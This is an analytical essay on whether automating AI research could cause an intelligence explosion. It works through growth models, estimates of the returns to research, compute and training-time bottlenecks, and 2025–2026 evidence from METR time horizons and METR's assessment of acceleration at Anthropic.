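Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each of them is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, since researchers working at the same time sometimes make the same discovery. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by about 29%.

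If β is above 0 and the number of researchers is fixed, growth is slower than exponential. Jones explained steady growth by an exponentially growing research workforce, and Bloom and colleagues later found that the chip industry's research workforce had grown this way too. The earlier model of chip density is Jones's equation with λ equal to 1.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Recent models usually let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. If the total computing power C stays fixed, the supply of AI labour is L = CA, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

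dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth law again, with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1, and growth is hyperbolic, exactly when λ is greater than β. That is the same as

r = λ/β > 1

where r, the returns to research, is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate r from the period when people did the research, because Jones's equation implies that efficiency grows r times as fast as a steadily growing workforce.

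Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the third takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and if that pattern continues, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling requires less than twice as much research as the one before.

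Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| β | r | p | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 19% shorter | 56 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 90 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | The same | 120 months |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.9 | 7% longer | 167 months |

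When β is 0.3, the model reaches a singularity after 64 months. When β is 0.5, it takes 179 months, or about 15 years. Crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. After three doublings, the cases with β at 0.5 and 0.7 are only five months apart, although the first leads to a singularity and the second slows down forever.

While r determines whether progress accelerates, λ affects how quickly the acceleration builds. Eth and Davidson leave duplicated effort out of their projections, which amounts to setting λ to 1. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling then takes 63% as long as the last, and the singularity arrives after 2.7 months. With λ at 0.6, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and the singularity arrives after about four months.

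*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that equations like these describe an explosion of efficiency, in which AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. Real AI systems could also use their research to become more capable, so the model is conservative in this respect.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. For image recognition, Epoch AI found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It compared this with growth in the number of researchers in the field and estimated an r of 1.4.

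The table adds two later estimates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the figure for language models, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the one for the cost of running them. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some cover 90% of the uncertainty and others 95%.

| Type of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
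|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating resources | 1.1 | Not given |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Data needed to learn Atari games | 1.6 | Not given |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | Not given |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Very rough |

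The last figure is a median efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. Jobs and degrees are crude measures of research effort because many of the programmers and graduates never worked on algorithms.

Most of these estimates are above 1, which favours acceleration, but most of the ranges include 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) puts r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden draw heavily on the same Epoch AI estimates as Eth and Davidson, so the agreement between the two papers is weak evidence. Ho and Whitfill call the case for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and warn that the underlying model may be wrong.

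Eth and Davidson adjust their figures upwards. Techniques applied after the main training run, such as giving a model tools, multiply the gains from better training and might double r. New abilities, which the efficiency figures mostly leave out, might double it again. Their best guess for r before allowing for fixed hardware is 1 to 4, but they estimated the size of both adjustments by judgement.

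The remaining uncertainty translates into an enormous range of calendar times. Suppose again that λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings of efficiency would then take about nine years at Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, about four years at the top of the range, and about 240 years at the bottom.

### The size of the first speed-up

Progress could also jump when AI takes over research, whatever the value of r, because the computers that trained the AI could then run many copies of it. In 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that they could run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model, and expected this to rise to many millions within a few years. They guessed that the extra labour might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

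The first AI able to do all the research might need much more computing power per task than this suggests. If it needed thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would then make the workforce grow, but the initial jump would be smaller.

A large jump could bring rapid progress even if r were below 1. With r at 0.7, no duplicated effort and a first doubling time of one month, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would rise about 30-fold in the first year, but progress would be much slower in later years. Someone who saw only the first year might easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

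### When AI can do only part of the research

Under the equation L = CA, enough weak researchers are equivalent to one strong researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading expert.

In Tadepalli's alternative, research consists of many tasks that all have to be done. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, so the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Acceleration therefore requires returns above 1 on both.

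Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. If an AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously needed people. This gives returns of 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22), compared with 1.07 for efficiency. Progress accelerated in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges. Tadepalli says the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

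The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, though even this depends on how well time horizons describe research. Models consistently fail at some tasks near their horizon, so some short research tasks could remain obstacles for a long time.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that applies before AI can do all the research. Progress can keep accelerating without extra people or computing power if the product of three quantities is above 1: r, the increase in research effort from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from more efficient software. In the simple model with L = CA, the last two multiply to 1, so the condition is that r is above 1.

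They set r to 1 for their calibration because software efficiency and the inputs to research had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On that scale, a one-point gain would have to make research at least 15% more productive for the feedback loop to sustain itself. They used engineers' reports of how much AI helped them to estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, which is about 60% of what the loop needs. They also found signs that the loop was strengthening. Because the estimate rests on self-reports, it is better evidence that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself than of the size of the shortfall.

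Partial automation could also cause temporary bursts of progress. Suppose that two steps of a training process use equal amounts of computing power, and AI becomes excellent at improving one of them. Even if that step eventually needed no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. The rapid acceleration could then stop until AI can also improve the other step.

### Scarce computing power for experiments

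Historical estimates of r come from a period when researchers had growing computing power. If new chips allowed them to run the experiments behind their discoveries, the estimates overstate how much the researchers themselves contributed. A large number of AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might then spend most of their time waiting for results. Experiments already use most research computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, with most of the rest going on experiments.

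How much this matters depends on whether AI labour can replace experiments. Suppose doubling both labour and experiments doubles research effort, while doubling labour alone raises it by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of 2. If the number of experiments couldn't grow, r would halve, so an estimated r of 1.4 would become 0.7 and progress would slow down. If AI labour couldn't replace experiments at all, adding AI researchers would eventually bring no benefit.

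However, more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency let researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips, labour and experiments would grow together and r would return to 1.4. This holds for experiments that train a model of a fixed size, but not if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest models, because companies would then use the efficiency gains to make each experiment bigger.

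Eth and Davidson offer some evidence that small experiments can be enough. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop them once the result is clear, and focus on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools. These are plausible ways around the obstacle, but predicting how a known design will perform at a larger size is easier than discovering a new design that works best at that size.

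Evidence on the other side comes from 2025 research by Gundlach and colleagues, which Tadepalli cites. They retrained older types of language model with and without particular innovations. They could explain a roughly 6,900-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that work better at larger scales. A factor of 2.6 over 11 years is only about 9% a year. If computing power stopped growing, efficiency could still grow faster than that, because researchers could discover new methods suited to the existing scale. But much of the past progress may have depended on moving to scales where nobody had yet looked for improvements.

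Economists have tried to measure how easily labour can replace experiments in AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. To allow for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower their best-guess range for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2. At the lower end of that range, a software-only loop would gradually slow down.

### Training time and the length of the loop

Each new generation of AI also takes time to train. If AI systems can only make successors slightly better than themselves, and every successor needs months of training, faster research can't shorten the wait.

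Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If efficiency rose 30-fold, a developer could train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time, cutting a two-month run to about 20 days. Eth and Davidson also expect developers to rely more on improvements that don't require training a model from scratch. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

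Ord argues that the time each trip around the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time, also changes what kind of growth is possible. A differential equation such as Jones's treats improvement as continuous, with every gain immediately speeding up the search for the next. In reality, a gain speeds up the search only after a full trip around the loop.

With k = 1, p = 2 and a starting level of 1, the growth law reaches infinity after one year in continuous time. If the gains instead arrive once a year, each year's level is the previous level plus its square, which gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is faster than any exponential, but a loop of fixed length can't reach infinity in finite time, however large the improvements are, because it completes finitely many steps and each adds a finite amount. Doubling times can be misleading here. The average doubling time falls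 from a year in the first year to about 34 days in the fifth, although the loop still takes a full year.

Solomonoff's model, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last, reaches a singularity because the loop itself keeps getting shorter. Ord's retelling leaves out the cost of hiring AI researchers. Sandberg sets out Solomonoff's equations, which can be written as

dN/dt = Sx and d(ln x)/dt = aN

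Here N is the number of researchers, human and AI, x is computing power per dollar, S is yearly spending on AI researchers and a is a constant. The research community starts at N = 1, all human, and at that size doubles x every four years. If the first year's spending would buy an AI workforce as large as the human one, the singularity arrives in four to five years. With a tenth of the spending it arrives in about 11 years, and with a hundredth in a little over 21. Spending less delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it, because the falling price of computing power eventually makes up for a small budget.

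The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that much smaller improvements would be enough. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to design the next, and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. The waiting times are then 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the waiting times are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on. A hundred generations then take about 10 years and a thousand take about 15, but the total grows without limit, so the process never reaches infinity.

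*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* turns this into a theorem for any process that improves in separate steps. The process has a singularity if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many loops fit into a finite period.
- The improvements add up to infinity.

A singularity doesn't require each improvement to be larger than the last. If each loop took half as long as the one before and added one unit, the process would still have a singularity. There would be no singularity if the nth loop took time proportional to 1/n, even if every loop brought an astronomically large gain. Ord thinks the time per loop is very unlikely to approach zero, so he expects growth will usually be super-exponential without a singularity.

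A lower limit on generation time might make little difference for years. In the case where β is 0.3, each doubling takes 19% less time than the last. If every doubling also requires a training run of at least three months, the limit first matters at the eighth doubling, and ten doublings take 58 months instead of 56. The limit rules out the singularity, but at month 64, when the original equation reaches infinity, efficiency has still risen 4,096-fold and is doubling every three months.

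### The likely phases of an explosion

Ord expects an explosion to start with exponential growth at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, research loops get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the loops can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before, if each loop still improves AI by the same percentage. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches some ceiling.

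The ceiling might come from the limits of intelligence itself, but AI could also stall earlier, for example by running out of useful training data or reaching the limits of its type of algorithm. In the growth model, r would fall below 1 and eventually reach 0 as improvements ran out.

In this sequence, exponential, super-exponential and S-shaped curves, which people often treat as rival forecasts, could each describe one stretch of the same process. Progress could also be dangerous without a mathematical singularity. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve never changed.

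### Why local measurements can't settle the outcome

Measuring r over the past few years can't show how far a process will go, because a singularity depends on returns at every later level of AI. Whether r has been above or below 1, it may not stay there. A good measurement would be enough if we knew that the growth law would hold with constant parameters, but that is an assumption about the future.

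Rising growth rates don't show that growth is hyperbolic either. Suppose a measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months, which is finite at every date. A forecaster who knew only power laws would wrongly conclude that the growth was hyperbolic. Ord still counts such measurements as evidence about whether an explosion is likely. They are least informative near the threshold of r = 1, where small differences have large effects, and many of the estimates of r are close to it.

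The choice of measure creates a separate problem. An infinite time horizon on METR's tasks, for example, wouldn't prove that an AI could do everything human experts can. Ord compares the horizon to the average time between failures. An AI that makes one mistake per 100 hours of work scores 100, one that makes one per 1,000 hours scores 1,000, and one that never fails has an infinite score. But the share of work done correctly rises only slightly between the last two, to 100%.

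An AI with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of tasks in METR's tests, however long they were. But it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another AI might be able to solve much harder problems. An infinite horizon therefore would not by itself make an AI a general superintelligence.

Efficiency has a similar weakness. Recent AI has improved quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but even unlimited computing power might not help much where nobody can score the result reliably. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. Progress in narrow abilities could accelerate for some time without similar acceleration in broad ones.

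### Loops through chip design and chip production

AI could improve more than software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also considers AI that designs better chips, and AI and robots that build more of them. Its estimates of the chance of acceleration leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Possible gain before physical limits |
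|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model | About 50% | 10^13 |
| Chip design | Many months to put new designs into factories and make enough chips | About 65% | A further 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | A further 10^5, or 10^14 with most of the Sun's energy |

The gains are in effective computing power, which combines software efficiency with the amount of hardware. The estimates are very rough, but they show why the process could continue even after software efficiency reaches its limit.

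Estimates of r are higher for chip design than for software. Eth and Davidson report Davidson's earlier estimates of about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though both may be too high. The earlier chip model, based on Bloom and colleagues' data, also implies an r of about 5, which is why growth in that model became hyperbolic once AI did the research.

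The argument for chip production is simpler. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, doubling the number of robots doubles how much they can build in the same time. That alone gives exponential growth, and any improvement in the robots makes it faster than exponential. Scarce materials could reduce the returns, although Davidson and colleagues note that innovation has usually more than made up for such shortages.

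The loops with the strongest returns are therefore the slowest. A software-only explosion could happen within months but may never start. One that relies on new factories is more likely to accelerate eventually, but would take years to get going. AI is also likely to automate software research first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can collect data on their own researchers. Chip design depends more on specialised knowledge passed between engineers, and chip production needs advanced robots.

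The loops can also reinforce one another. AI companies can spend revenue from better models on more chips and data, which help produce even better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that acceleration depends on the loops' combined strength. If software contributed 0.7 of the required strength and reinvested revenue contributed 0.4, progress would accelerate even though neither loop was strong enough alone. Evidence that r is below 1 for software would therefore count against a sudden software-only explosion, but not against a slower acceleration through the whole industry.

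### The most useful measurements

The most useful single measurement for predicting whether progress will accelerate would be how quickly leading AI models are becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about acceleration, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations where costs fell most slowly, and in 85% of the fifth where they fell fastest. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of about ten, partly because outside researchers know little about how companies have trained their models since 2024.

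r also depends on how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide spending between researchers, data, experiments and running AI models for research. They found no public figures for the last, which would show how much AI labour a company buys. They also want to know what share of technical advances comes from AI, a more direct measure than how much faster engineers feel they are working.

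Experiments could test whether scarce computing power is a real obstacle. A company could randomly give some research teams more labour and others more computing power, and compare their progress. The extra labour could come from AI, which would cost less than hiring people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, though their answers would be guesses. Ho and Whitfill also think targeted experiments would do more to resolve the dispute than further estimates from historical data.

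Ord recommends tracking generation times, especially for the main training run and the later training on tasks with checkable answers. If these times kept falling while each generation still brought a large improvement, a rapid explosion would become more likely. If they stopped falling, growth could still be fast, but its percentage rate would rise only if each generation brought a larger improvement than the last.

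Much of this information is available only inside AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes visibility into the automation of AI research its first priority. Researchers would also need to repeat the measurements, since a single estimate of r can't show whether returns are falling as AI improves. The most direct test would be to hold a company's computing power constant while its supply of AI labour grew. If software efficiency then kept doubling at ever shorter intervals over several generations, the software loop would be strong enough, at least for the range of abilities tested.

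## Has AI progress already sped up?

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, AI should be improving faster now than it did a few years ago. It is improving faster on tasks whose answers a computer can check. It is harder to tell how much of this acceleration AI itself caused, and whether the growth rate is still rising.

### Time horizons in 2026

In January 2026 METR revised the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty or easy to cheat. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The table shows how quickly the leading models' horizons doubled on each set of tasks.

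| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In both columns, horizons grew faster in the more recent periods. But the measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. The revision cut the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The first row barely changed because METR did not retest any model from before 2023.

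The increase was gradual enough that informed observers disagreed about it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer record. Greenblatt called this somewhat but not much faster than before. A large expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, might have produced eight-hour horizons by then, but had not.

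The next jump came in February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that in January she had predicted a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% interval for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can't do to find the limit of its ability, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest in the suite.

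METR's next update, on 20 November, used new and harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly twice the long-run pace. The 27-hour figure is close to Cotra's January median forecast, which had looked far too low in March.

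The doubling time does not seem to have kept shrinking during 2026. At 3.6 months, or about 110 days, it is longer than the 89 days that METR estimated in January for models since 2024. The longest time horizon also doubled more slowly. It doubled every 3.7 months as it rose from one hour in February 2025 to five hours and 20 minutes in November 2025, then about every five months as it rose to 27 hours a year later. The last two figures come from different sets of tasks, and harder tasks might have lowered the newer one. Still, time horizons are better evidence that growth sped up around 2024 than that it is still speeding up.

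Errors in the human timings probably don't explain the faster trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for failed human attempts, small samples and tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed attempts had a larger effect on the horizons themselves, raising them by 28% to 47%. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. In that case, those tasks would look too short, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one.

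### Tasks that need judgment

Faster progress on METR's main tasks doesn't show that AI is improving equally fast at everything research requires. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI capability, which mainly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on another test, in which models had no outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

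METR's November update included some tasks that are harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models were asked to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on hard-to-score tasks, so these weaknesses may not last. But the weaknesses matter for recursive self-improvement, because researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking before anyone can check an answer.

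AI agents' performance on real research inside AI companies is similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours, about a tenth of the best figure on METR's tasks.

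### Scoring the forecasts from March 2025

When Kwa and colleagues introduced time horizons in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. We can use the November 2026 update, published 20 months later, to test the forecasts someone might have made at the time.

The linear forecast depends on which past period the forecaster extends. The horizon grew by 60 minutes in the 72 months from GPT-2 (February 2019) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), a rate that would add 17 minutes over the next 20 months. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it grew by about 2.5 minutes a month, which would add 49 minutes. The steepest line runs through the last two record-holders, o1 at 39 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less than three months later, and would add about two and a half hours.

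| Forecast from March 2025 | Horizon in November 2026 | Error against 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 27 times too low |
| Linear trend since 2019 | 1.3 hours | 21 times too low |
| Linear trend since GPT-4 | 1.8 hours | 15 times too low |
| Linear trend from the last two records | 3.5 hours | 8 times too low |
| Doubling every seven months | 7 hours | 4 times too low |
| Doubling every four months | 32 hours | 1.2 times too high |
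| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 48 hours | 1.8 times too high |

The forecasts that assumed no change or a linear trend did badly, and so did the one based on the original paper's headline result, a seven-month doubling time. A forecaster could have done better at the time by extrapolating only from 2024 models. Their doubling time of 143 days gives a forecast of about 19 hours.

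The comparison is only approximate. METR used different tasks at the two dates, and 27 hours is the top of a range of estimates for different models. An error in the tasks would cancel out only if it affected both sets equally. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put the latest figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises along part of METR's scale, so multiplying the horizon by the same amount may not always represent the same progress.

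These errors are too small to explain why the simplest forecasts missed, but large enough to make the last two rows hard to tell apart. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one doubling, a result of 27 hours is about six times as likely under four-month doubling as under seven-month doubling. It is only 1.4 times as likely under four-month doubling as under the accelerating forecast. The test therefore gives good evidence that growth was faster than the long-run trend, but almost none about whether the growth rate was still rising.

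### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Time horizons measure the models that companies release, but can't show why those models improve. METR needed access to a company to study that. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

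METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

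A constant yearly gain on this index corresponds roughly to exponential growth in time horizons, as it does on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. If the yearly gain doubles, time horizons therefore double in about half the time, which changes a forecast much more than a one-off doubling of capability would.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make its progress look too slow in the comparison.

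Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at the old pace. He argues that the unreleased internal models rule this out, because their scores keep rising steeply after the jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump in scores with Mythos followed by a rise 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump of this kind raises the average growth rate for the year in which it happens, but not necessarily for the next.

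METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without that extra help would be 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" there. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further acceleration over the next year.

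Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was removed. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up its competitors. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, which a reader would need to judge the 80% figure. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. During the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

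Whether this progress meets Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress is also disputed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company must observe or expect progress at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed, so the filing only weakly supports METR's estimate of past progress.

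### A different answer from Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

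But a month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November.

The two statements may be compatible. AI could be doing much of the work at Google DeepMind while only making up for the problems getting harder, as adding researchers did in the chip industry. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and executives have reasons to make their companies sound advanced. Anthropic had similar reasons, since it was preparing to go public while METR did its work, but METR's access makes its estimate more credible than a company's own.

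Both companies' results could also be right, since one may have automated more of its research than the other. OpenAI's position is somewhere between them. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but the company warned that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

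### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra calculates that AI would have to speed up researchers by far more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Progress comes partly from growth in training compute, which has not accelerated, so better software would have to account for the whole increase. If software used to supply half of progress, it would now have to supply three times as much to double the total. If it used to supply two-thirds, it would have to supply 2.5 times as much.

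If labour and experiments matter equally and the growth in experiments hasn't changed, tripling research output takes nine times as much labour. Under a range of assumptions, Cotra gets a factor of four to nine. The easier discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses that the present speed-up in labour is about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, which fits this estimate but doesn't confirm it. METR (2026) argued in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

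The last step in Cotra's calculation shows why the speed-up might fade. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year. If it started to grow at twice that rate, it would rise ninefold a year. With r at 1, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, research effort would also have to rise ninefold a year to sustain that growth. Companies can't hire people that quickly, so AI would have to become much more useful every year just to maintain the new pace, and even more useful for progress to accelerate again.

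Cotra expects that AI progress might keep accelerating. If more capable AI keeps shortening the work of AI development, extrapolating the recent acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls that extrapolation naive, and it is based on one year of faster progress.

### Why faster progress is not yet an explosion

Feedback can make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate forever. Suppose people and computing power alone would raise AI's capability by one point a year, on a scale where steady exponential progress is a straight line, and each point gained speeds up research enough to produce k more. As with the neutrons in Fermi's reactor, the total gain is 1/(1 − k) points a year if k is below 1. Progress settles at twice its old rate if k is 0.5, and the loop sustains itself only if k reaches 1.

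We would therefore expect AI to double the speed of progress if the loop had half the strength it needs. If AI accounts for 80% of METR's estimated increase, it has made progress 1.8 times as fast, which implies a k of about 0.44. With the same 80% share, the low end of METR's range (1.3) implies a k of 0.19 and the high end (3) implies 0.62, so k is below 1 across the whole range.

The calculation assumes that the growth rate has already settled, but it may not have. If recent models have not yet had their full effect on research, k is higher than these figures. If part of the speed-up was a one-time jump, k is lower. k can also change as AI learns to do more of the work.

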